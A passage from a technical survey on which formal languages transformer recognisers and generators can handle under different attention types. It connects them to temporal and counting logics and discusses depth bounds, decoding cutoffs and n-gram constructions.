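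The translation from transformers to formulas relies on the same kind of counting as the AC0 bound. Without position encodings, the number of possible vectors does not depend on the length of the string. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2 vectors before the first layer and at most 8 after it, 80 after the second and 6,560 after the third. Each vector can have its own formula, which is true exactly where that vector occurs. Once the vector at the current position is known, so is the score of every vector it might attend to. The head then reads vector v if no earlier position has a vector with a higher score and no position since the latest v has a vector with the same score. The first condition can be written with "not previously" and the second with "since". The resulting formula can be exponentially larger than the network, but it is finite and works for all lengths.

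These transformers cannot recognise PARITY, which is not star-free, but they can recognise balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. For depth 2, Yang, Chiang and Angluin give a short program that first marks every bracket directly next to its partner. In (())(()()), this leaves the two outer pairs unmarked. The program then checks that the unmarked brackets alternate between opening and closing.

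### Self-attention, position encodings and depth

Standard transformers use non-strict masking, so each position can also attend to itself. Without position encodings, this weakens the network, because it can no longer distinguish a symbol from an immediate repetition of it. Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that such networks recognise only those star-free languages in which immediately repeating a symbol never changes whether a string belongs to the language. They can recognise (a⁺b⁺)*, in which blocks of a's and b's of any length alternate, but not (ab)*, because it contains ab and not abb.

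Position encodings enlarge the class of languages that transformers can recognise. Sines and cosines with rational frequencies repeat after a fixed number of positions, so they can mark positions as odd or even. With these encodings and strict masking, transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0. This class includes the language of even-length strings of a's, which is not star-free, but it does not include PARITY. With an encoding that marks the middle of the string, transformers can also recognise a non-regular language, the strings of the form #aᵐ#bᵐ#.

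Adding a layer also always lets a network recognise more languages. With k layers of future-masked rightmost-hard attention, a network can check whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k a's in a row, ignoring any c's, but it cannot check for k + 1. This limit holds at any width, whereas Chen and colleagues' bound for softmax attention depends on width and precision.

None of these theorems applies directly to softmax attention. Yang, Chiang and Angluin call hard attention a stepping stone and argue that it may be more realistic than it looks, because trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions and fail to learn PARITY.

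### Leftmost-hard and fixed-precision softmax attention match only "previously"

Replacing the rightmost rule with the leftmost one makes the network weaker. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) shows that masked transformers with only leftmost-hard attention recognise exactly the languages definable with P as the only temporal operator. A head that finds the first position where ψ is true and reads whether χ is true there computes P(ψ ∧ ¬P ψ ∧ χ), which does not need "since". A leftmost head cannot follow a condition that keeps switching on and off, because the first match stays the same as the string grows, while the latest match changes.

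Li and Cotterell proved that softmax attention at fixed precision has the same limit, given strict masking and no position encodings. Average-hard attention at fixed precision also has this limit. Only finitely many numbers can occur in such a network, so formulas can represent them as in the hard-attention proof, except for the sums inside attention.

The denominator of softmax is a sum of non-negative numbers. If the network rounds after every addition, this sum stops changing once enough terms have been added, so a formula needs to count only up to a fixed limit. Formulas can count this way using the operator P. For example, P(ψ ∧ P ψ) means that ψ was true at least twice. The weighted sum of values has a bounded number of non-zero terms, because very small weights round to zero.

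That same rounding is an obstacle in the other direction, where a transformer has to compute P ψ. A head can attend evenly to all earlier positions where ψ is true, but if there are too many, every weight becomes zero and the head wrongly reports that there are none. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second head in the next layer, which attends only to positions where ψ is true and the first head found an earlier match. There are never too many of these, because the first head stops finding matches at some point. In their example, a head can attend to only one position before its weights vanish:

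| | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ and first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where the second head succeeds. The last row shows the correct value of P ψ.

A language is definable with P exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The language of strings that begin with b qualifies, because the first symbol settles the answer. The language of strings that end in b does not, because its automaton goes back and forth between "last symbol was b" and "last symbol was not b". Nor does (ab)*, whose automaton alternates between expecting an a and expecting a b. Li and Cotterell also prove this limit directly, by showing that a formula that nests P at most K deep cannot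 distinguish K copies of ab from the same string with one more a at the end. For K = 3 these strings are ababab and abababa, and only the first is in (ab)*.

Without position encodings, fixed-precision softmax attention cannot recognise (ab)*, although a generator needs only the current symbol to produce it. Rightmost-hard attention is strictly stronger here than the softmax attention it is meant to approximate. Position encodings can restore some of the lost power. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) uses them to build the "yesterday" operator, which looks up the previous position, from two heads. Odd positions use a head that finds the latest even position, and even positions use one that finds the latest odd position.

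### Local attention adds "yesterday"

Some language models use local attention, in which a head sees only a window of the most recent positions. This is usually done to reduce computation, which then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. Li and Cotterell (2026) showed in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that local heads can also make a transformer more expressive. They again assume fixed precision, strict masking and no position encodings.

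A head with a window of one position computes Y. A network with only such heads recognises exactly the languages definable with Y, in which a fixed number of symbols at the end determine whether a string belongs. It can check whether a string ends in a, but not whether it begins with a. Ordinary heads, which the paper calls global, have the opposite strengths. A hybrid network with both kinds of head recognises exactly the languages definable with P and Y. These include (ab)*, by the formula above, and every language that depends only on which short blocks of symbols occur and on how the string begins and ends.

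In this theory, wider windows make local heads less expressive. A head that attends to two positions can detect an a in one of them, but it cannot always determine which one. Even with global heads added, no network whose local heads all have the same window of two or more positions can recognise the strings that end in a. Position encodings that repeat with a period at least as long as the window remove this disadvantage. Narrow windows may require more depth, however, because replacing one head that has a window of k positions can take up to k layers.

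Hybrid networks cannot recognise every language that the full logic can define. One example is (a(ab)*b)*, the language of balanced brackets of depth at most 2, with a as the opening bracket. After a long run of ab, the most recent symbols are the same whether or not the run lies inside an outer pair. The "previously" operator is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because a string can enter and leave outer pairs any number of times. The "since" operator can define this language, and rightmost-hard attention can recognise it.

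### Counting describes softmax with more precise attention

Counting logic extends temporal logic with terms #φ, which count the positions up to and including the current one where φ is true. Its formulas compare sums of these terms, each possibly multiplied by a whole number. The formula for MAJORITY is #1 > #0, evaluated at the end of the string. The formula for balanced brackets of one type requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets at the end and no position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones.

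Attention can compute these comparisons if its sums are precise enough. A head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the fraction of them where φ is true. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them also compares the counts. Barceló and co-authors introduced a counting logic of this kind in 2024 and showed that average-hard attention can simulate it. In 2025 Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that counting formulas recognise exactly the same languages as softmax transformers that round numbers to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

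With the extra precision, softmax attention can recognise some languages that P alone cannot define. A string is in (ab)* exactly if #a − #b is 0 or 1 at every position and 0 at the end. If the difference can also be 2, the same condition defines (a(ab)*b)*. Whether softmax attention can recognise such simple regular languages thus depends on the theorem's assumptions about rounding.

### Tests on strings longer than those in training

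Li and Cotterell tested their theorem by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500, with 512 samples per length. The transformers had five layers, vectors of 64 numbers, strict masking and no position encodings. The researchers did 15 training runs for each language, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted the language as learned if at least one run classified every test string correctly.

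| Language | Operators that define it | Best run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| begins with b | P | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| contains a | P | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| contains a and, somewhere later, b | P | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| ends in b | Y | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| contains ab as a block (three or more symbols) | P and Y | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| (ab)* | P and Y | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| (a(ab)*b)* | since | 83.4 | 64.2 |
| PARITY | none of the four | 52.1 | 50.6 |
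| equally many a's, then b's | counting | 83.3 | 53.6 |

The transformers learned exactly the languages definable with P. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, scored perfectly on every language in their best runs, so the training data were sufficient. The result for strings beginning with b differs from that of Chiang and Cholak, whose unmasked networks with position encodings did barely better than guessing on a similar task. Li and Cotterell suggest that masking may be a more robust source of positional information than encodings.

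The results closely match the theorem, but rounding cannot explain the failures. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that attention could spread evenly over 500 positions without any weight rounding to zero. At these lengths, a network could in principle have used the counting formula for (ab)*. The experiments suggest that training tends to produce solutions within the P fragment, even when the numbers are precise enough for others.

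The 2026 paper repeated the test with the same lengths, comparing local, hybrid and global attention. Half of the heads in the hybrid networks were local. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent without position encodings, with a window of one position for the local heads:

| Language | Operators | Local | Hybrid | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends in a | Y | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.1 |
| ends in ab | Y | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
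| begins with a | P | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| contains a and, somewhere later, b | P | 71.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| contains ab as a block | P and Y | 72.5 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| (ab)* | P and Y | 52.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| {a,b,d}\*a{c,d}\* | since | 78.4 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| (a(ab)*b)* | since | 75.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

The hybrid networks handled the first six languages perfectly up to length 500, as the theory predicts. The 100.0 for {a,b,d}\*a{c,d}\* is rounded, since no hybrid run with this window was error-free beyond length 114. Global attention scored 99.8% on the last language, compared with 83.4% in the earlier experiment, so near-perfect scores are possible outside the predicted class.

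That last language is also a poor test. With rotary position encodings, which represent the distance between two positions, purely local networks with a window of four classified strings of up to 500 symbols perfectly. Five layers with this window can reach back only 20 symbols, so the last 20 symbols must have been enough to classify the long test strings, although in general an error can occur anywhere in a string.

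Position encodings did not make up for missing local heads. With rotary encodings, the best global network's score on (ab)* fell from 97.2% to 61.3%. Li and Cotterell also trained small language models on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. Hybrid attention with a window of one predicted the text best with all three position encodings they tried. They advise caution about this result because the models and the dataset were small.

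## What changes when the same network predicts the next symbol

The characterisations in the previous section all concern recognisers. One can isolate the effect of generation by keeping the network's layers and changing only the output. After each prefix of a string, the network then marks every symbol, and EOS, as allowed or forbidden next. Yang, Svete and colleagues studied both this yes-or-no form of generation and the form with real-valued probabilities.

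Temporal logic lets us compare the two uses because it can describe these networks at every position. A recogniser needs one formula, which is evaluated at the last symbol (or at the start marker, if the string is empty) to determine whether the network accepts the string. A generator needs one formula for each symbol and one for EOS, all evaluated at every position. The question is whether one can convert an acceptance formula into next-symbol formulas, and back, without introducing new kinds of temporal operator.

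Any recogniser can be converted into a generator for the same language, unless that language is empty. Converting a generator into a recogniser requires a logic with both the "yesterday" and "historically" temporal operators. In some logics that lack one of them, generators can produce languages that no recogniser in the same logic accepts.

### From recogniser to generator

Suppose the formula φ recognises a language. After reading a string u, the generator should allow EOS exactly if u is in the language, so φ itself can serve as the rule for EOS. It should allow a symbol σ exactly if uσ is a prefix of some string in the language. The rule for σ must therefore test a string one symbol longer than the one the network has read. The proof handles the prefix condition first, then the extra symbol.

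The truth values of φ's subformulas at the current position, together with the next symbol, determine their truth values at the next position. For instance, P ψ will be true at the next position if ψ or P ψ is true now, and Y ψ will be true there if ψ is true now. The possible combinations of truth values therefore act as the states of a finite automaton. For each state, one can check whether some further symbols lead to a state in which φ is true. The prefix formula is true exactly when the current combination is a state that passes this check.

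The proof accounts for the proposed symbol σ by rewriting the prefix formula so that it is true now exactly when the original would be true after σ. The formula σ becomes "true", and the formula for any other symbol becomes "false". Y ψ becomes ψ, P ψ becomes ψ ∨ P ψ, and "χ since ψ" becomes ψ ∨ (χ ∧ (χ since ψ)). Neither stage introduces a temporal operator not already in φ.

A small example is the language of strings with any number of a's followed by a single b. The formula b ∧ ¬P b, read at the last symbol, recognises it. Over the alphabet of a and b, the automaton has four states:

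| String so far | b | P b | b ∧ ¬P b | Can it still become a string of the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, or only a's | false | false | false | yes, by adding b |
| a's (or nothing), then one b | true | false | true | yes, it already is one |
| last symbol a, with a b before it | false | true | false | no |
| last symbol b, with a b before it | true | true | false | no |

The two states marked "yes" are those in which P b is false, so the prefix formula simplifies to ¬P b. Rewriting it for one more symbol gives ¬(b ∨ P b), which means "no b so far". The generator allows a and b while this holds, and it allows EOS when b ∧ ¬P b holds. It therefore writes a's until it writes a b, then must stop.

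After the string ba, all three rules output no, but the definition of a generator doesn't allow dead ends. In such cases, the proof lets the generator allow everything. This is harmless because the generator has already forbidden the a after the b, so it never reaches ba. The fix fails only for the empty language, where the generator would be at a dead end before the first symbol.

### The size of the prefix formula

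With s subformulas, the prefix formula may have to list 2ˢ combinations of truth values (more than a billion at s = 30), so it can be exponentially larger than φ. Only the "and", "or" and "not" part of the formula grows, because the construction reuses the temporal subformulas of φ without nesting them more deeply. A network would therefore need wider feed-forward layers but not more attention layers.

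There is probably no fast general way to construct prefix formulas. Yang, Svete and colleagues argue this from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any string makes a given formula true. A formula is satisfiable exactly when the empty string is a prefix of some string that makes it true, so evaluating its prefix formula on the empty string decides satisfiability. This evaluation takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for constructing prefix formulas would also make satisfiability decidable in polynomial time.

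Satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas whose only temporal operator is "historically", and also for those whose only temporal operator is "yesterday", so a polynomial-time construction for either kind of formula would imply P = NP. For formulas with both operators, satisfiability is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, so a polynomial-time construction would imply P = PSPACE.

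These results concern the time needed to find the formula, so a short prefix formula might always exist but be hard to find. This difficulty doesn't change which languages a generator can produce, since formulas in the logic can be any size. It matters more for networks of limited size, and for richer classes of languages, where the prefix question for a single string can be NP-hard.

### From generator to recogniser

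A recogniser that imitates a generator has to check every step of a finished string. Let φ_σ be the generator's rule for the symbol σ. At a position that holds σ, the step was legitimate if φ_σ was true one position earlier. The formula σ ∧ Y φ_σ expresses this, and joining these formulas with "or" for all symbols gives a formula C, "the generator allowed this symbol here". At the first symbol, "yesterday" refers to the start marker, where C counts as true by default. The recogniser then evaluates

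C ∧ H C ∧ φ_EOS

at the last symbol. The first two parts check all the steps, and the third checks that the generator allows the string to end.

For (ab)*, the rule for a is "the last symbol was b, or the string is just starting", and the rule for b is "the last symbol was a". Substituting these rules into C gives the recognising formula from the previous section, except for the treatment of the end marker. The conversion adds one "yesterday" to look back one position and one "historically" to repeat the check at every position.

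If the logic already has both operators, or can define them, generators and recognisers handle the same non-empty languages. This is the case for full temporal logic, and so for rightmost-hard attention. The theorem also covers the logic with P and Y, which can define H. The table applies it to the masked networks without position encodings that the previous section matched to temporal logic:

| Network | Operators | Are generators stronger? |
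|---|---|---|
| Rightmost-hard attention | all four | no |
| Fixed-precision softmax, ordinary and local heads | P and Y | no |
| Leftmost-hard attention | P | yes |
| Fixed-precision softmax, ordinary heads only | P | yes |
| Fixed-precision softmax, local heads with a window of one | Y | yes |

In the last three rows, (ab)* is enough to show the difference.

### A language that needs only the last symbol

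The generator for (ab)* needs no temporal operators, because its rules depend only on the last symbol. It allows a or EOS after the start marker or b, and only b after a. For the string abba, it allows the first a and the b after it, but forbids the second b because the last symbol is already b. This excludes the string, whatever follows. The rules would wrongly allow EOS after abb, but this causes no error because the generator never reaches abb.

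A recogniser has to reject the input abb, and the operator P is not enough for this. Once P ψ becomes true, it stays true at all later positions, so each subformula of this form can switch at most once. A formula has finitely many such subformulas, so after enough copies of ab, none of them switches any more. From then on, the value of the whole formula depends only on the current symbol.

When m is large, the string made of m + 1 copies of ab and the string made of m copies of ab followed by a single b both end in b, and all the P subformulas have settled to the same values. The formula therefore has the same truth value on both strings, although only the first is in (ab)*. Since this happens even when the formula is evaluated at the last symbol, the end marker is not the source of the problem.

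Recognisers limited to "yesterday" cannot recognise (ab)* because they depend only on a fixed number of symbols at the end of the string, so they cannot distinguish a long run of ab from the same string with its first two symbols swapped. All these networks can, however, implement the generator for (ab)*.

Li and Cotterell's theorems are compatible with this, although their statement that transformer language models are exactly as expressive as transformer recognisers seems to contradict it. One theorem shows that formulas with P can simulate every next-symbol prediction of a fixed-precision softmax network. Another shows that, for every automaton that never returns to a state it has left, such a network can generate that automaton's language. The first theorem limits each individual prediction but not the set of strings that a series of predictions produces. For example, formulas with P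 can express every prediction needed to generate (ab)\*, but they cannot define the language itself.

The same paper's language-model experiments do not settle the matter either. Li and Cotterell trained generators on three languages, none of them (ab)\*. On the two languages whose automata never return to an earlier state, the generators always predicted a permitted symbol. On the third, whose automaton does return, the best generator did so 98.3% of the time. A classifier trained to identify the automaton's state from the network's internal vectors could not fully separate the states of the third language. That fits a network limited to P, but it does not show that returning to an earlier state always makes a generator fail, because the automaton for (ab)\* returns to one at every second symbol.

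### Why (aab)* and PARITY remain out of reach

The advantage of generation is small. In (aab)\*, two a's come before each b, so the last symbol no longer determines what may follow. After aaba only a may come next, and after aabaa only b. A generator limited to P has to distinguish these cases with P subformulas, so the argument about switching applies again. After enough copies of aab, no P subformula switches any more, and the generator's rules depend only on the current symbol. That symbol is a after both the first and the second a of a new copy, so the generator allows the same next symbols in both places and is wrong in at least one.

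Yang, Svete and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting operators. Recognising (aab)\* requires one "yesterday" nested inside another, and converting a generator into a recogniser adds only one, so a generator needs at least one. Their proof relies on immediate repetitions of a symbol having no effect on formulas whose only operator is "historically". This holds only if the operator includes the current position. If it is strict, meaning it excludes that position, a formula can count repetitions up to a limit, but the argument about switching still applies. Leftmost-hard attention and fixed-precision softmax attention without position encodings can therefore neither generate nor recognise (aab)\*, while rightmost-hard attention can do both.

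PARITY is as hard to generate as to recognise. Any bit string can be extended to one with an even number of 1s, by adding another 1 if necessary, so a generator for PARITY must allow both 0 and 1 at every step. It must allow EOS exactly when the number of 1s so far is even, which means that its rule for EOS is a recogniser for PARITY.

This argument does not depend on the type of attention. If every string can be extended to a string in the language, the generator must allow every symbol at every step, and its rule for EOS must recognise the language on all inputs. MAJORITY is another example, since adding enough 1s puts any string in it. So is the language of strings over a, b and c that contain the substring ab. For such languages, any theorem that rules out a recogniser also rules out a yes-or-no generator with the same network body. For (ab)\*, by contrast, most strings cannot be extended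 to a string in the language. A generator never reaches those strings, so its rules can give any answer on them.

### Fewer layers for the same strings

Generation can also reduce the number of layers a network needs. For balanced brackets of one type, a generator in the counting logic of the previous section only needs to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It always allows an opening bracket, allows a closing one if more brackets have opened than closed, and allows EOS if the numbers are equal. A recogniser must also check that closing brackets did not outnumber opening ones at any earlier position, so it has to count the positions where an inner comparison of counts fails. Comparing the totals once is not enough, because ()() and )(() have the same totals and the same last symbol, but only the first is balanced.

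In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) measured such differences in depth exactly for the softmax networks that counting logic describes. They showed that, without position encodings, masked networks with k layers recognise exactly the languages of formulas whose counts are nested at most k deep.

One layer is enough for one level of counting, because a head can compare two counts by averaging, as it does for MAJORITY. On a long string the average may be very close to zero, but the network rounds down, so a negative average always ends up at least one unit of precision below zero and a non-negative average stays non-negative. The feed-forward layer can then determine the sign.

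The test languages consist of alternating blocks of a's and b's. Lₖ contains the strings with exactly k blocks, starting with a block of a's, where each block can be any nonzero length. For example, L₂ contains aabb and abbb, and L₃ contains aaba. A network with k layers can recognise Lₖ but not Lₖ₊₁, however wide it is.

The construction for Lₖ checks whether symbols occur in a given order, with or without others in between. A string is in L₃ exactly if it contains a, b, a in that order but not b, a, b. Each further symbol in the sequence takes one more level of counting.

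In the simplest case of the lower bound, one layer cannot recognise L₂. One level of counting gives only the total number of each symbol and the current symbol. The strings aabb and abab have the same totals and the same last symbol, but aabb has two blocks and abab has four.

The general proof removes one level of counting at a time. Each string is represented as a path on a grid that goes one step right for every a and one step up for every b. The innermost comparisons are linear inequalities between the numbers of a's and b's, so each divides the grid along a straight line. Because there are finitely many lines, a large enough rectangle always contains a smaller one, itself as large as needed, that no line crosses. While the path stays inside the smaller rectangle, these comparisons keep the same values, so the proof can replace them with fixed truth values.

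The path must first reach that rectangle, so the proof fixes the beginning and end of the string. It places the rectangle so that each round adds only one block to the fixed beginning. After k − 1 rounds, a formula that started with k levels of counting has one left, and the fixed beginning has k blocks. The formula's output no longer depends on the order of the symbols in the part that is still free. One order gives the whole string k + 1 blocks and another gives k + 3, so the formula misclassifies one of the two strings.

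### Two blocks that a generator need not check

With k layers, the same networks can predict the permitted next symbols for Lₖ₊₂ but not for Lₖ₊₃, so they can handle two more blocks as generators than as recognisers. In L₃, for example, EOS is allowed only in the third block. A generator can detect this block with one layer, by checking that the current symbol is a and that there has been at least one b, whereas a recogniser needs three layers for L₃.

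The appendix to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* explains where the two blocks come from. The first block needs no check because the task includes only beginnings of strings in the language, which all start with a. The last needs no count of its own because the current symbol shows whether it is a block of a's or b's. Only the blocks in between require counting. The strings aabb and abab show why one layer fails on L₄. Both are beginnings of strings in L₄, but the generator may stop only after abab, and one level of counting cannot distinguish the two.

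Yang, Svete and colleagues trace the gap to the same cause as in (ab)\*. The counting logic has no "yesterday" operator or equivalent, so a recogniser cannot check a generator's steps without extra depth. Formulas that can also count later positions recognise L₂ₖ₋₁ with k levels of counting, because they can start from a symbol in the middle and check outwards in both directions. A generator cannot do this because it works from left to right, and the later symbols do not exist yet.

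Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested the prediction for generators by training networks of one to ten layers on L₃ to L₁₂. For each language they used 800 training strings of 201 to 250 symbols, with randomly placed block boundaries, and tested the networks on strings of up to 400 symbols. The network had to say at every position whether the string could end there or had to continue to a later block, and a string counted as correct only if every answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct strings for the smallest depth that should suffice, and for one and two layers fewer:

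| Language | Smallest sufficient depth in theory | Accuracy at that depth | One layer fewer | Two layers fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₃ | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| L₄ | 2 | 100 | 22 | – |
| L₅ | 3 | 100 | 51 | 11 |
| L₆ | 4 | 100 | 37 | 8 |
| L₇ | 5 | 100 | 49 | 20 |
| L₈ | 6 | 95 | 75 | 52 |
| L₉ | 7 | 95 | 66 | 29 |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 96 | 77 | 49 |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 96 | 31 | 46 |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 62 | 27 | 30 |

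The results match the theory exactly up to L₇. For longer sequences of blocks, networks of the predicted depth no longer reach 100%. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about what some setting of the weights can do, because training may not find that setting. The researchers suggest that width, the variety of the data and the training of deep networks may also affect the results. Networks just below the predicted depth often score well above zero, so a network that must fail on some strings can still be right on many.

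The experiment tests only the theory's claims about generators. If it were a test of recognition, a single layer's score of 100% on L₃ would appear to contradict the theorem. The researchers chose prediction partly because training a recogniser also requires strings outside the language, and the choice of those strings can strongly affect what the network learns.

They also left out position encodings, because they expected networks with these encodings to fail only on extremely long inputs. They proved, using a different family of languages, that each additional layer still lets a network recognise more languages when it has sine and cosine encodings, rotary encodings or ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

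## Which probability distributions a transformer can define

The generators in the previous section marked each symbol as allowed or forbidden. Language models instead give each symbol a probability, and because softmax never outputs zero, they give every string over the alphabet a nonzero probability. We therefore need a rule that treats small probabilities as zero to define which language such a model generates. Alternatively, we can compare the probabilities directly.

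### Cutting off improbable symbols

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) requires every symbol, including the end marker, to have probability at least ε, a definition often called ε-generation. The paper applies this definition to balanced brackets with k types and nesting depth at most D. At most k + 1 symbols can come next in such a string: an opening bracket of any type, and either one closing bracket or the end marker. The largest possible ε is therefore 1/(k + 1).

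Their generator has two layers. In the first, each position averages over the string so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The result is d/i, where d is the current depth and i the position. The network removes the factor 1/i by building a vector whose direction depends only on d, which layer normalisation scales to a fixed length. In the second layer, each position uses hard attention to find the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. For example, after "([]" the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one. The network therefore gives high probability to ")" and to any opening bracket, but not to "]".

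People also cut off improbable symbols when they sample text from a language model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes between changing the distribution and drawing a symbol from the changed distribution, two operations that descriptions of text generation often merge. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable symbol. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and co-authors described in 2020, adds symbols from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen value p. Both sampling methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

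These rules can yield different languages from the same network. Suppose a softmax model has learned (ab)\* imperfectly. At the start and after b, it assigns probability 0.60 to a, 0.39 to EOS and 0.01 to b. After a, it assigns 0.98 to b, 0.015 to a and 0.005 to EOS.

| Rule | Kept at the start or after b | Kept after a | Strings it can generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, EOS | a, b, EOS | all strings over a and b |
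| threshold of 0.1 | a, EOS | b | (ab)\* |
| greedy | a | b | none, since abab… never ends |
| top-2 | a, EOS | a, b | (ab)\* and others, such as aab |
| nucleus, p = 0.9 | a, EOS | b | (ab)\* |

Top-k sampling cannot generate exactly (ab)\* for any k, because the number of permitted symbols changes from step to step. Nucleus sampling can vary that number, but it works only for suitable values of p. With p = 0.5 it excludes EOS, so the text never ends, and with p = 0.985 it allows aab. A fixed probability threshold can fail when many symbols are equally good continuations. If there are twenty, each has probability 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 forbids them all, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep eighteen.

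Without any cut, about 95% of the strings drawn from this model are in (ab)\*. Small errors matter more in longer texts. If a model gives forbidden symbols a total probability of 1% at every step, only about 37% of its texts are free of them after 100 steps. Such a model can satisfy the definition of ε-generation and still produce mostly invalid long strings.

### The case against reducing a model to a set of strings

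In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) consider it a category error to study language models as recognisers, because a language model is by definition a probability distribution over strings. They object that this approach makes the recognised language depend on something outside the model, either a threshold or a classifier attached to its vectors, and that it leaves out the probabilities, which they regard as essential to language modelling.

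Suppose two models both write ab repeatedly and give forbidden symbols a negligible probability. After each copy, the first stops with probability about ½ and the second with probability about 1/100. With ε = 0.005, both generate (ab)\*, but the first writes one copy on average and the second about 99. With ε = 0.02, the second generates the empty language, because its probability of stopping is always below ε.

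Svete and Cotterell therefore call two models equivalent only if they give every string the same probability. This is the right standard for claims about distributions. Sets of strings are still useful when, for example, a program must produce only valid bracket strings and their relative frequency does not matter.

### Building an n-gram model exactly

By this stricter standard, Svete and Cotterell prove that transformers with hard attention can represent every n-gram model. An n-gram model predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it, so a bigram model (n = 2) uses only the current symbol to predict the next. Here is a bigram model over a and b:

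| Current symbol | Pr(a) | Pr(b) | Pr(EOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The transformer represents the current symbol as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its output matrix has one column for each possible current symbol, containing the natural logarithms of the probabilities in that symbol's row of the table. If the current symbol is a, multiplying the matrix by the vector selects the scores −1.61, −0.36 and −2.30. Softmax exponentiates these scores to get 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then divides by their sum, which is already 1. The network therefore reproduces the table exactly. The string ab has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.105.

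For larger n, the network also needs attention. In one construction, n − 1 heads in a single layer each read a different one of the last n − 1 symbols. The position encodings contain unit vectors of the form (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)), and the dot product of two unit vectors reaches its maximum of 1 only if they are identical. A head can therefore find the previous position by comparing the vector for t at the current position with the vector for j + 1 at each earlier position j, since these match only at j = t − 1. A feed-forward network then combines the symbols into a vector with one entry for every possible history. For a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this vector has about 2.5 billion entries.

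A transformer can also define the same distribution with one head in each of n − 1 layers, which pass earlier symbols forward one position at a time. A single head in a single layer is enough if the precision grows in proportion to the string's length. Svete and Cotterell conclude that one cannot tell whether a network has learned an n-gram model by inspecting individual heads.

If some probabilities are zero, the construction needs scores of minus infinity, which the proof permits. The theorem also covers sparse attention, which is differentiable like softmax but can give positions a weight of exactly zero. It does not cover softmax attention, but Svete and Cotterell conjecture that softmax can approximate distributions whose average string length is finite.

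The theorem gives only a lower bound on what transformers can define, and n-gram models are a small class. For example, a transformer with one head that attends to the first symbol can make the probability of stopping depend on that symbol however long the string is, which no n-gram model can do.

### Finitely many values against infinitely many

Allowing real-valued outputs also changes the comparison between recognisers and generators. Yang and colleagues study recognisers that output a non-negative number instead of yes or no. With rightmost-hard attention, strict masking and no position encodings, only finitely many vectors can occur at the last position, so the output takes only finitely many values. They show that these recognisers define exactly the functions that divide all strings into finitely many star-free languages and assign the same value to every string in a language.

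A generator avoids this limit because it multiplies one factor for every symbol. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with (½a)\*, in which each further a halves the weight. The generator either writes another a or stops, with probability ½ each, so the string of n a's has probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹. Without the extra factor of ½ for stopping, the weights of all strings would add up to 2. The probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are all different, so no recogniser of this kind can output them all.

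In the other direction, (1a)\* gives every string of a's the weight 1. A recogniser can define this function, but a generator cannot, because the weights add up to infinity. Generators and recognisers are therefore incomparable, meaning that each can define functions that the other cannot.

(1a)\* is a less informative example than (½a)\* because it is not a probability distribution. A recogniser's outputs come from a finite set of values, so infinitely many positive weights would have an infinite sum. If the weights must add up to 1, only finitely many strings can have positive weight. A generator with the same attention can reproduce any such finite distribution by keeping track of the string so far. Generators are therefore strictly more expressive here when only probability distributions are considered.

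The limit to finitely many values depends on the type of network. Chiang and Cholak's softmax-attention recogniser for PARITY outputs a probability that varies with input length, so its output can take infinitely many values.

### Why a hidden choice separates two kinds of automata

As generators, transformers with rightmost-hard attention define the same distributions as deterministic weighted automata that do not count in cycles. A deterministic automaton is always in one known state, which determines the probabilities for the next symbol. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same symbol can lead to several states, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that could produce it.

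With yes-or-no outputs, deterministic and nondeterministic finite automata recognise the same languages. A deterministic automaton can imitate a nondeterministic one by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in. There are finitely many such sets, so the deterministic automaton needs only finitely many states.

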